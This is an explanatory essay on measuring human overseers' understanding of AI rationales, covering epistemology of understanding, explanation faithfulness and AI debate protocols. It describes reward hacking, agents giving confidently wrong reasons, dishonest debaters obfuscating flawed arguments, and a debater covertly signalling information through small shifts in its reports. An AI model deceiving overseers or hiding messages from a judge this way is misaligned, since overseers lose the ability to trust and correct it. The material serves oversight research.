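# Measuring how well human overseers understand an AI system's reasons

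## Overseers, outputs and rationales

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring the system and intervening when its behaviour is wrong or harmful. The overseer is the person who does this, and can accept, correct or stop what the system does. An output is whatever the system delivers, such as an answer, a recommendation, a piece of code or an action like sending a payment. Overseers can often tell that an output is right without knowing why the system produced it. In the same way, a teacher with an answer key can mark a sum correct without knowing how the pupil reached the answer, even if the pupil made two mistakes that cancelled out. Measuring an overseer's understanding means finding out how much they know about why the system produced an output, beyond whether the output is right.

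### Who does the overseeing

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build their definition of oversight on the same two activities, partly in response to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They define monitoring as continually observing a system's behaviour against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. An overseer can intervene by vetoing or correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, passing a decision upward, or having the system retrained or redesigned. The paper also specifies that an organisation has to assign oversight deliberately, so a customer who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer.

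*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition of oversight: the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. It treats monitoring the system's performance as a separate duty that the same person may also hold. It also uses the term "oversight person" because of the connotations of "overseer" in the United States. The choice of definition affects whose understanding is worth testing. A radiologist who corrects the system's report on one patient is overseeing it under either definition, but a developer who studies months of aggregate results is doing so only under the wider one. The wider definition suits the subject better because both people need some grasp of how the system works.

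A familiar kind of overseer is the reviewer, such as the radiologist, who accepts or overrides single outputs. Other overseers work while a model is still in training. Human raters indicate which of the model's outputs they prefer, and the training process uses those preferences to adjust the model. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sets out why this supervision can go wrong. Raters have limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, biases and moral blind spots, and AISI assumes that the model has more expertise in the task than they do. For example, a rater who reads a program may be unable to tell whether it will run. Training passes raters' systematic errors on to the model, whereas a reviewer's slip affects only one decision. These problems have led to interest in scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems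 whose work people cannot easily judge unaided. AISI describes these methods as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones. For example, another model assists the rater, or two models argue against each other and the rater judges the debate.

Software developers now oversee agents, which are systems that use tools to plan and carry out tasks on their own. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers said they set limits on what the agent could touch and worked out a plan with it before it started, then reviewed the result when it had finished. They rarely watched it work. They had trouble reviewing the results. One developer said of agent-written code that "my understanding of it is very surface level", because the developer had not written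 it. The sample is small and the interviews date from July and August 2025, but the amount of agent-written code has grown a great deal since.

In *Cloud Next ‘26*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated, up from 50% the previous autumn, and described it as "approved by engineers". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 the company could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into production to its model Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation gives a figure of over 90% of code contributions for September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a contribution in the prospectus and that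 no third party has verified the internal records behind the figure. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wrote in an amended version of the prospectus that it does not expect to be able to let Claude build successive frontier models fully autonomously and safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

An engineer can approve code while understanding it thoroughly or hardly at all. Yet under both academic definitions, an overseer needs some understanding to do the job. Gaube and colleagues hold that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, control over one's own actions, fitting intentions, and epistemic access. They define epistemic access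 as sufficient knowledge of the decision situation, which they explain as a sufficient understanding of what the system is doing, the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects. This knowledge need not be perfect, only enough to achieve the aims of the oversight. Sterz and colleagues use "knowledge" and "understanding" interchangeably here, as people do in ordinary speech, although many philosophers think they are different states.

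### A refusal that was right by luck

At a hypothetical bank, a language model reads each business loan application and recommends approval or refusal, with written reasons. A loan officer then accepts or overrides the recommendation. Of 1,000 recommendations, 700 are approvals and 300 are refusals. Fifty of the 1,000 are wrong, meaning that the bank's lending rules, applied to the true facts of the application, require the opposite decision. An approval can therefore be right even if the borrower later defaults. An officer who accepted every recommendation without reading it would make the right decision 950 times, but would miss all 50 errors that the bank employs an officer to catch.

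One of the refusals concerns a haulage firm that wants to borrow £150,000 and would repay £36,000 a year. The bank lends only where a firm's yearly cash flow is at least 1.25 times its yearly repayments, so this firm needs £45,000. The model took a figure of £21,000 from the accounts, gave inadequate cash flow as its reason, and recommended refusal. But £21,000 was the cash flow for a single quarter. The figure for the year was £84,000, which is more than enough. The firm also owes overdue tax, however, and the bank's rules forbid lending to any firm that does, so the refusal is correct and counts among the 950.

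Two officers, Harris and Novak, each review this file and accept the refusal. Harris accepts it because the model had the same error rate, one in twenty, in earlier batches and because its written reason sounds sensible. His grounds are reasonable but a little weaker than 95% implies, because the overall rate doesn't show how the errors divide between approvals and refusals. If all 50 errors were among the 300 refusals, only 250 of the refusals, or 83%, would be right.

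Novak opens the accounts and notices that the £21,000 covers only one quarter. She enters the yearly figure and reruns the application, changing nothing else. The model now recommends approval, even though the overdue tax is still in the file. She accepts the original refusal because of the tax, knowing that the model arrived at it by luck.

A count of correct decisions would score the two officers equally on this file, but they differ in how well they can handle what comes next. If the haulage firm asks why the bank turned it down, Harris will pass on the model's reason, and the firm will try to improve a cash flow that is already sufficient when it ought to be paying its tax. If the next applicant has healthy accounts and overdue tax, Novak, unlike Harris, has some reason to expect a wrong approval and look out for it, though her evidence is limited because she has rerun only one case.

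### Three things to grasp about one output

Novak knows that the system's output, a refusal, is correct. She also understands its rationale, meaning why the system produced it, which is that the model mistook a quarter's cash flow for a year's. And she understands the subject matter that makes the output correct, which is the rule about overdue tax and the fact that this firm owes some. An overseer can know some of these things without the others. Harris knows only that the refusal is correct, or at least very probably correct.

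A credit specialist who knew nothing about the model, and never saw its recommendation, could work through the file and explain exactly why the bank must refuse the loan. An engineer might trace the refusal to the misread figure without knowing whether a bank should lend to the firm.

A competent human colleague's reasons for a decision are usually the reasons that make it right, so someone who understands the subject matter can easily assume they also understand the colleague's rationale. A good credit analyst, for example, refuses the haulage firm because of the tax, which is also what makes the refusal right. With an AI system, somebody has to check that the system's reasons are the ones that make the decision right. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended, as one way agents come to produce right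 outputs for wrong reasons. They conclude that users have to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced.

### The rationale and the explanation of it

More exactly, the rationale consists of the considerations that actually led the system to its output, whether or not the system or anyone else states them. The word need not imply that a language model deliberates as a loan officer does. In the haulage firm's case, the refusal depended on the number 21,000 appearing where a yearly figure belonged, and the recommendation was reversed when 84,000 replaced it. A rationale can be a mistake, as it is here, so it is not the same as a justification.

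An explanation is an account of the rationale, given to a person by the system or by someone else. It may be true or false. The model's written reasons and an engineer's report on the model are both explanations. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the rationale.

An explanation can be faithful to the model's reasons and still be false about the case. The written reason that Harris and Novak saw, inadequate cash flow of £21,000, is faithful because the refusal did depend on that figure. It is also false about the firm, and an officer who compares it with the accounts can find the mistake. Suppose the written reasons had cited the overdue tax instead. That statement would be true of the firm, and the tax is an excellent ground for refusal, but the explanation would be unfaithful. The refusal depended on the cash-flow figure, and once Novak had corrected it, the model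 recommended approval despite the overdue tax. An officer who checked this version against the file would find no errors, and would wrongly conclude that the model refuses firms with overdue tax, when it had in fact overlooked the tax. The faithful explanation is therefore more useful to someone who has to catch the next error, even though it contains a falsehood.

Faithfulness comes in degrees because most explanations fall somewhere between a full account and an invention. Reasons that cited both the cash flow, which affected the output, and the firm's short trading history, which did not, would be partly faithful. An overseer could not tell which part was faithful by reading the reasons more carefully, and would need evidence about the system, such as Novak's rerun.

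In practice, people often skip this step. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of how it actually worked, and judged the quality of the output by how good the plan seemed. This assumes that the agent followed the plan. Another developer in the study estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10% of the time, but still sounded very confident. This is one person's impression, not a measurement, but it illustrates the problem that an unfaithful explanation can look exactly like a faithful one.

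### Two questions

Whether oversight should aim for Harris's state or Novak's depends partly on how we judge oversight. Gaube and colleagues assess it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, Novak's understanding must be justified by the harm it prevents. She needed time to open the accounts and rerun the application, and across 1,000 files the bank might catch more of the 50 errors by using those hours in some other way. Someone who thinks the haulage firm deserves the real reason for its refusal will be less inclined to decide by counting errors.

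The bank's log doesn't show whether either officer understood the model's reasons for the refusal, because it records the same acceptance for Novak and Harris. Asking them whether they understood would not distinguish them either, since Harris read a sensible reason, agreed with it, and may sincerely answer yes. A test has to require something that Novak can do and Harris cannot. For instance, the bank might show them both a new application from a firm with good cash flow and an unpaid tax bill, and ask what the model will recommend.

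## How understanding differs from knowledge

Harris correctly believed that the bank was right to refuse the haulage firm, but it is less clear whether he knew it. A lucky guess is not knowledge, so knowledge must take more than true belief. The usual proposal was that the believer also needs good reasons, until Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) described cases in which a person has good reasons for a true belief and still lacks knowledge.

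In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But the company is going to choose Smith, who also has ten coins in his own pocket. Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but Gettier points out that it is true because of coins Smith has never counted, so it is not knowledge. Philosophers still argue about what Smith lacks, but roughly, knowledge is true belief that is not true by accident.

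Harris is in much the same position if he accepted the refusal because of the model's written reason. He reasoned from a false premise about cash flow to a conclusion that is true only because of the overdue tax. His other evidence, the model's past record, shows only that the refusal was probably correct.

### Knowing why and understanding why

A loan officer can know the single fact that the model refused a loan. She can also know why it refused, which many philosophers take to be knowledge of one more fact, that the model refused because it treated a quarter's cash flow as a year's. Understanding why it refused seems to require some grasp of how the refusal depends on that figure. She can also understand a whole subject, such as bank lending or the model itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this "objectual understanding". People also say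 they understand that a meeting starts at two, but they usually mean only that they know it.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding why is anything more than knowing why. Hannon, in *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding*, traces to Aristotle the view that understanding why is just knowing why. On this view, to understand why your eyes are watering is to know that they are watering because you are chopping onions. Most philosophers of science have held some version of this view. Grimm (2006) defends it in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* against several leading philosophers of knowledge, including Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig.

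Zagzebski (2001) argues in *Recovering Understanding* that we know propositions but understand structures, such as a car, a piece of music, a person's character or a web of causes, and that we often represent these structures in pictures or diagrams. In DePaul and Grimm's summary, Kvanvig holds that understanding why something is so means seeing how one's belief in it connects with one's other beliefs, and that the connection must be real.

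Ordinary language provides evidence both for and against distinguishing understanding from knowledge. Hannon notes that many languages have separate verbs for the two, such as *savoir* and *comprendre* in French, which would be surprising if they were the same state. Yet Alison Hills, who also separates them, concedes that it sounds wrong to tell someone "you understand why, but you do not know why". Philosophers have therefore looked for specific ways in which the two differ.

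### Degree and luck

Understanding comes in degrees, so one loan officer can understand the lending rules better than another. But it sounds odd to say that one officer knows better than the other that the haulage firm owes tax. Most philosophers treat knowledge of a fact as all or nothing, though some hold that a person with stronger evidence knows the fact better.

Understanding could consist of knowledge and still come in degrees, even if knowledge is all or nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christoph Kelp equates the fullest possible understanding of something with complete and perfectly connected knowledge of it. On his view, the closer someone comes to that ideal, the better their understanding is. They count as understanding something outright if they are close enough to the ideal to be likely to succeed at whatever tasks the situation requires. Similarly,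 each answer on an exam can be right or wrong while the total score is a matter of degree.

Kvanvig tries to separate understanding from knowledge by appealing to luck. He imagines someone who reads an accurate history of the Comanche people and comes to see why they dominated the southern plains of North America. Most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she could easily have picked up one of those. Many philosophers would say she was too lucky to have knowledge. Kvanvig thinks she still understands, because once her beliefs are true, understanding depends only on whether she sees how they fit together, not on how she acquired them.

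Grimm replies that understanding does depend on how a person came by their beliefs. Suppose someone slips a hallucinogen into Albert's coffee, and he hallucinates his dog bumping a table and knocking a vase to the floor. By coincidence, this is really happening in front of him. Albert has true beliefs about the dog and the vase, and he connects them correctly, but it seems wrong to say that he understands why the vase fell.

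Grimm then considers two versions of the Comanche case. If the author made everything up and happened to be right, the reader gains neither knowledge nor understanding. If the author is reliable and only the other books are bad, the reader can gain both. Grimm borrows an example from John Hawthorne, in which six children each pick a book at random and only one of the books correctly names Vienna as the capital of Austria. Hawthorne finds that people who hear the story say the child with that book knows the capital. But if a reader has believed twenty books of lies about other subjects before she reaches the good one, we hesitate to credit her with knowledge or understanding. Grimm concludes that a reader has either both or neither.

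Duncan Pritchard takes a position in between. Suppose you ask a real fire officer why your house burned down and get the right answer, but everyone else nearby in a fire officer's uniform is in costume and would have told you something false. Pritchard holds that you understand why the house burned down but do not know why. But he agrees with Grimm that you would not understand why if you had asked someone in costume who happened to guess right.

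This point of agreement is the important one for oversight. The bank's model might usually invent its written reasons, and on one file the invented reason might happen to match the rationale. By Kvanvig's standard, but not by Grimm's or Pritchard's, an officer who believes that reason and sees how it leads to the refusal understands why the model refused. One question about that file would not show whether she had been lucky, but questions about twenty files probably would.

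Hills gives a different case. A student reads about Napoleon's career, rightly concludes that he was a great military leader, and can explain why. A teacher whom the student trusts then denies it because of an irrational dislike of Napoleon, which the student doesn't know about. The student ignores the teacher. Hills says that the student still understands why Napoleon was a great leader but no longer knows it, because the teacher's word is evidence against it. Hannon doesn't share this intuition. He finds it just as natural to say that the student only thinks he understands, and he doubts how much such intuitions can show.

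### Useful falsehoods

Knowledge is factive, meaning nobody can know something false. Understanding why an event happened seems to be factive too. If faulty wiring burned down your house and you blame an arsonist, you do not understand why it burned down.

Catherine Elgin argues that understanding a whole subject, unlike knowing a fact, can rest partly on falsehoods, because science is full of useful ones. A seven-year-old who thinks that people descended from apes has some understanding of evolution, although biologists say that people and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not strictly an ape. Copernicus held that the Earth travels round the sun in a circle, Kepler corrected the circle to an ellipse, and astronomers have since corrected Kepler. Each understood the planets better than those before, and Elgin does not think that even today's theory is the final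 truth. Physicists also use the ideal gas law, which describes a gas that does not exist.

Pritchard answers that scientists who use the ideal gas law do not believe it is literally true. They treat it as a convenient fiction, and a physicist who took it for fact would understand gases less well. This answer is convincing for the physicist but less so for the child, who actually believes that people descended from apes.

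Kvanvig allows some false beliefs, as long as they are not central to the subject. An expert with a few minor facts wrong can still understand the subject, while someone with an elaborate delusion cannot. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody has properly explained what makes a belief central. Kvanvig's rule also seems harsh, because it implies that one false central belief destroys a person's understanding of a large subject.

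Wayne Riggs uses "intelligibility" for the state of someone whose beliefs form a coherent pattern, whether or not they are true. A conspiracy theorist can have intelligibility. Harris had it too, because Harris's false beliefs fit together: a firm with too little cash flow is the sort of firm that a bank refuses.

### Being told and being sure

People can usually pass on knowledge by telling each other things, but understanding is harder to pass on. Grimm describes getting into his car to find all the gauges dead. A mechanic tells him a bad ignition switch is the cause. He has an excellent reason to believe this, but he has no idea how a bad switch could cause it. Similarly, a student can accept every step of a proof, and take a teacher's word that it explains the theorem, without seeing how the theorem depends on the steps.

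A reviewer of Grimm's paper objected that the driver does understand something, since he understands that the gauges would be working if the switch were not broken. Grimm is sympathetic to this. Being told may therefore give a person a little understanding, which differs from the mechanic's in degree. A model's written reasons are also a kind of testimony. An officer could correctly learn from them that a cash-flow figure led to the refusal, and still have no idea what the model would do with any other figure.

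Zagzebski also claims that understanding is transparent, meaning that people can tell from the inside whether they have it. In her words, "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". She thinks a person can, however, know something without knowing that they know it.

Grimm's counterexample to Zagzebski's claim is a refrigerator that has stopped working. You notice that the cord is unplugged and think you understand why it stopped. But a short circuit may have broken it, and someone may have unplugged it afterwards for fear of fire. If so, you don't understand why it stopped, however clear it seems to you. Grimm grants that Zagzebski's claim is more plausible for concepts, where no outside fact can show that a person is mistaken in this way.

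The philosopher of science Henk de Regt makes a related distinction between the feeling of understanding and understanding itself, and argues that a person can have either without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) credits this distinction with helping to revive interest in the subject. Finnur Dellsén's imaginary pupil Alice may have understanding without the feeling. After failing every assignment this year, she works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem on her own, but it seems to her no different from her earlier failures. Dellsén thinks she plainly understands the theorem, though Hannon is not so sure. Of the proposed differences, transparency is the one an overseer has most reason to reject, since it would make Harris's sincere "yes" sufficient proof that he understood.

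### What grasping adds

Philosophers usually call what the driver and the student lack "grasp". Grimm argues that agreeing to more statements is never enough to grasp how one thing depends on another. But "grasp" is a metaphor, and an examiner can't test for it without a more definite account. Grimm takes one from James Woodward, who ties grasp to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Someone who grasps how the gauges depend on the switch can work out how changing the switch would affect them. Novak showed this ability when she changed the cash-flow figure to see what the model would do.

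Hills gives the most detailed account of the abilities. Call the fact that needs explaining *p* and the reason for it *q*, and let *p′* and *q′* be a similar fact and a similar reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills holds that someone who understands why *p* can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain *p* in their own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that probably *p*;
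4. conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that probably *p′*;
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

Suppose *p* is the refusal of the haulage firm and *q* is the misread quarterly figure. An officer who had memorised the engineer's report could do most of what is on the list, but she could not answer questions about *p′* and *q′* in a similar case, such as a bakery that has also sent in quarterly accounts. Hills accepts that people can have these abilities to different degrees, so a score on such questions can represent a degree of understanding. Treating understanding as an ability makes it testable, because an examiner can set a task and see whether the person can do it. Researchers in explainable AI have since built on this idea.

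Kelp objects to accounts that treat understanding as an ability. He imagines a being that knows everything but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. It seems to understand everything, so perhaps understanding is not an ability. A defender of these accounts can reply that a being that only stored facts would not understand them. In any case, human overseers are not omniscient, and an examiner can find out what they understand only by getting them to do something.

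Performing well might be what understanding is, or only evidence of it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past observations and is right on 83% of the test questions. The other uses Newton's formula and is right on only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. The table understands falling objects better if understanding is just performing well, but if performance is only evidence, the formula may understand them better, because it captures how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues are writing about machines, but an officer who had memorised hundreds of the model's past recommendations would be similar to the table. Testing her on cases that differ from the old ones would help to show whether she understands the model's reasons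 or has only memorised its recommendations.

Some skilled people can do more than they can explain. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), counts the trained ability to find a tumour in an X-ray as a form of understanding, even if the expert cannot explain the method. Such an expert would fail at least one item on Hills's list, explaining things in her own words. If Stuart is right, an examiner who accepts only spoken or written explanations will miss some understanding.

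Grimm counts understanding as knowledge. He thinks some beliefs involve more than agreement, and compares two people who know that 2 + 2 = 4, one because a teacher said so and the other because she sees that it must be so. Both know it, but only the second has grasped it. Grimm and Hills disagree about whether understanding is knowledge, but they could give a loan officer the same exam.

### What it means to understand more

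If understanding comes in degrees, one officer can understand the model better than another in several ways. She may grasp more dependencies, such as how the model's recommendation varies with a firm's trading history as well as its cash flow. Her beliefs may also be more accurate. For example, Harris might think the model always fails to account for unpaid tax, while Novak has found out that this happens only when the cash flow looks healthy.

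She may also connect facts better. Two officers could both know that the model misreads quarterly accounts and that seasonal businesses often send them in, but only one might combine these facts and start watching for wrong refusals of seaside hotels. Finally, she may be able to apply what she understands more widely, for example to equipment leases as well as business loans. Stuart rates a skill more highly if it holds up when the surroundings change, and it seems reasonable to rate understanding the same way.

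Breadth and accuracy do not always improve together. An overseer who comes to believe ten new things about the model, four of them false, gains breadth but loses accuracy. Anyone who reports understanding as a single number has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Simplified explanations of opaque models

A large neural network has too many parts for anyone to follow how it reaches an output. Researchers in explainable AI try to make such systems understandable, often by building a simpler model that roughly imitates the original. Since the simpler model never matches the original exactly, Elgin's question about useful falsehoods applies here too.

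In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argues that the field should aim for understanding rather than traditional explanations. A traditional scientific explanation must be true, and Páez thinks nobody can give a true explanation of a single decision by an opaque model, because the decision can't be traced through the network. Elgin and Kvanvig have argued that understanding has weaker requirements, so a simplified model may still provide it. Páez adds that different audiences need different kinds of help. Researchers often build explanations that suit themselves, but doctors and parole officers are not going to become computer scientists.

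His claim about true explanations looks too strong for a case like the haulage firm. Novak learned something true about why the model had refused from a single rerun, without looking inside it. What Novak learned would not count as an explanation if explanations had to trace every step of the computation, but for Woodward it is enough to know what would have happened if things had been different.

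The LIME method does something similar on a larger scale. To explain one refusal, it makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the original model on each to get a recommendation. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the real application. The formula adds up the effects of the features, and LIME lists the features with the largest effects. For the haulage firm, it might show that cash flow had a large effect and overdue tax almost none.

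Critics object that this is a rationalisation. The formula works quite differently from the original model and sometimes gives a different answer, so it may leave people with a false belief about why the model did what it did. Defenders compare the formula to the ideal gas law or a frictionless plane, which physicists learn from although they are false. They argue that an explanation can give people real understanding without matching the original in every respect.

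The comparison is fair, but it means that Pritchard's condition applies here too. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working. LIME's report can help an officer understand the refusal if she knows that it holds only for applications much like the haulage firm's, but it may mislead her badly if she takes it as the model's general policy and applies it to a hotel chain. Her understanding depends partly on knowing where the simplification stops holding. The bank can check this by asking her about both kinds of firm and comparing her answers with what the model does.

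Emily Sullivan asks instead whether people can use an opaque model to understand something other than the model itself. Stuart reports that she compares AI models with the toy models of science, which are very unrealistic but can still help to explain real phenomena. One difficulty is link uncertainty, Sullivan's term for not knowing which features of the world the parts of the model correspond to. For example, an economist might train a model to predict which firms will go bankrupt, hoping to learn why firms fail. Knowing how every layer of the network works would not help her much if she had no evidence that the patterns it had picked up were real causes of bankruptcy.

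The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Greco's distinction between the thing a person understands and the vehicle through which they understand it. Someone who studies a map of Manhattan normally wants to understand Manhattan, not the map. An economist uses her model to understand the business world, whereas a loan officer who wants to know why the bank's model refused an application is trying to understand the model itself.

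### Knowing or understanding, output or rationale

Both knowledge and understanding can concern either a model's outputs or its rationales, so an overseer who asks about the model's reasons may be seeking only knowledge. An officer who has heard the rationale from an engineer may merely know it, while the credit specialist who never saw the model's recommendation understood why the refusal was correct. A bank that wants to assess its officers must therefore decide whether to ask about the output or the rationale, and whether to pass or fail officers on knowing the right fact or to give them a graded score for what they can work out from it.

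| | The output: is the refusal correct? | The rationale: why did the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowing** (usually all or nothing) | A reliable credit specialist has told the officer that the bank must refuse this firm. | A reliable engineer has told the officer that the model took a quarter's cash flow for a year's. |
| **Understanding** (a matter of degree) | The officer can work out what the bank should do if the firm pays its tax, or if its cash flow then drops below £45,000. | The officer can work out what the model will recommend once someone corrects the figure, or when another firm sends in quarterly accounts. |

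## Whether oversight should secure correct outputs or understanding of reasons

Testing loan officers on why the model refuses loans would take time and money that the bank could instead spend on making the model more accurate. The bank could then ask officers only to confirm that the model's recommendations are right. Some philosophers think people can rely on an accurate system without any explanation of its outputs. Others think anyone who acts on a recommendation must be able to find out why the system made it.

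### The argument from reliability

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sets out the case for relying on systems that nobody can explain, although he ends up rejecting it. It comes to roughly this:

1. An institution may use a decision procedure if it gives the right outcome often enough.
2. Adding a sufficiently accurate AI system to a procedure makes it give the right outcome often enough.
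3. People can find out how accurate a system is without understanding its reasons.
4. So an institution may use a sufficiently accurate system even if nobody understands its reasons.

Buijsman compares the first premise to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but for Rawls a form of trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. A verdict is then justified if the court followed that form. Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine, where doctors have long used effective treatments without knowing why they work. He warns that if hospitals prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed.

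However, people may be entitled to more from a procedure than accuracy. A defendant should be allowed to speak in her own defence even if the court would have reached the same verdict without hearing her. The first premise is therefore doubtful whenever a decision is about someone who is entitled to take part in it.

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend the third premise. They hold that a doctor can justifiably trust a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system calculated it. They judge reliability by the system's test scores, by how people specified, built and maintained it, and by whether its inputs make sense to experts. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it scored well, because experts do not think face shape indicates criminality. Experts can judge this if they know what information the system uses, even if they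 don't know how it combines that information.

But a system is reliable only for certain kinds of cases, and someone has to identify them. Harris relied on a record of one error in twenty, which didn't show how often the model was wrong about firms that send in quarterly accounts. The bank would need some idea of what the model responds to in order to see that these firms were a separate group with its own error rate. The third premise holds when new cases closely resemble those in the record, and it gets weaker as the resemblance decreases.

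Buijsman also points out that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, so an institution will not always have to choose between them. His main objection is that the second premise leaves out the people who act on the system's outputs.

### Which decisions need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that some decisions need explaining but denies that AI systems in general must be explicable, meaning able to give the considerations behind their outputs. He thinks the requirement applies to the decision, not to the person or system that makes it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother, but doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. He thinks it would be silly to require children to be able to explain everything they do.

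A refused loan can change the course of someone's life, so Robbins thinks the refusal needs reasons. A bank's fraud detector, by contrast, only locks a credit card until the customer confirms the payment. Mistakes are annoying, but the customer can correct them, so the bank only needs to know how well the detector performs. Robbins also describes a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It identified 93% of cases correctly, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that if it misses a case, the patient is no worse off than without it. He does worry that operators might stop listening for cardiac arrests that the system has not flagged.

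Robbins holds that the purpose of an explanation is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. In a loan decision, the explanation should therefore go to the loan officer, who can tell whether an applicant's debts are high enough to matter. The applicant might also want it, but for other purposes, such as learning what to change before applying again.

Robbins concludes that banks should not use machine learning for loan decisions at all, not even explainable models. He argues that an officer can check a model's reasons only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. But if the bank knows that, an explainable model is redundant, because a programmer can write those considerations into an ordinary program, and anyone can then see why it refused a loan.

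This argument is strong against using machine learning to choose the lending rules. The bank in the example already knows its rules, and a program could easily compare cash flow with repayments. But the model made its mistake earlier, when it took the figure from the accounts. Firms lay out their accounts in many ways, which is a good reason to use a language model to read them. People can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. In one of Robbins's own examples, a model refuses a loan partly because the applicant is short. A loan officer could reject that reason at once, even if she could never write down a formula for good lending.

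### Judging work that nobody can follow

Sometimes people have to settle for correct outputs because the work is too long or too difficult for them to follow. AI debate is a method of scalable oversight for such cases. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a piece of software:

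1. The first system writes the code and claims that it is correct.
2. The second system claims that one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input.
3. The first works through the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
4. The second disputes a single step, in which the function calls a library of ready-made code. It claims that the library behaves differently.
5. The first cites the library's documentation.
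6. The second replies that the software runs on a different version of the library from the one in the documentation.
7. The judge looks up which version the software uses, and decides the debate.

The judge has checked one small fact and has not read the rest of the code. If the second system is good at finding flaws, the first will probably lose whenever its code has one, so training encourages it to write correct code. Researchers who study debate try to prove that this works. A protocol succeeds if the first system answers almost all questions correctly once neither system can do better by changing its strategy. The proofs assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly.

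Earlier forms of debate had a weakness called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest system could break an easy question into many difficult subclaims, at least one of them false, and its opponent might know there was a flaw but be unable to find it. To address this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have one system, the prover, break its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, give the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the judge can check. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by making its mistakes impossible to find.

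Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as its opponent. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. An argument that needs 100 independent subclaims all to be true is not stable, because if each is 99% likely instead of certain, the chance that they are all true falls to about 37%. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues think is the safer mistake.

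None of these guarantees concerns how much the judge understands. Suppose the bank holds a debate about whether to refuse the haulage firm. One system argues that the bank should refuse because the firm owes tax, and the other claims the firm has since paid. An officer checks the tax record, finds the debt still unpaid, and upholds the refusal. Her verdict is right and she knows a good reason for it, but she has learned nothing about the misread quarterly figure that led the lending model to refuse.

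The bank could also hold a debate about the rationale itself, for example whether the refusal depended on the £21,000. If the officer learned that it did, she would know one more fact about the model but might still be unable to predict what it would do with the next firm.

### True evidence that misleads

A debate can also reach the right verdict and leave the judge with a false belief about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and one system proves it with true evidence but selects evidence that points towards neglected maintenance. The judge gives the correct verdict but may also come to blame the maintenance crew, whom nobody in the debate has accused.

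The paper analyses this mathematically in an earlier debate protocol. At each step of a long computation, one system reports the probability that the next digit is 1. The other system can challenge any report, which the judge then tests by sampling. Because samples vary, the judge has to tolerate small errors. The reporting system can use this tolerance to signal whether some hidden hypothesis is true, by shifting every report slightly up or slightly down.

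Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shifts hardly affect the system's chance of winning. Even at the protocol's most lenient setting, their proof covers only shifts below 1/2,400. One shift that small reveals almost nothing, but the information grows in proportion to the number of steps, so a very long debate could reveal a good deal.

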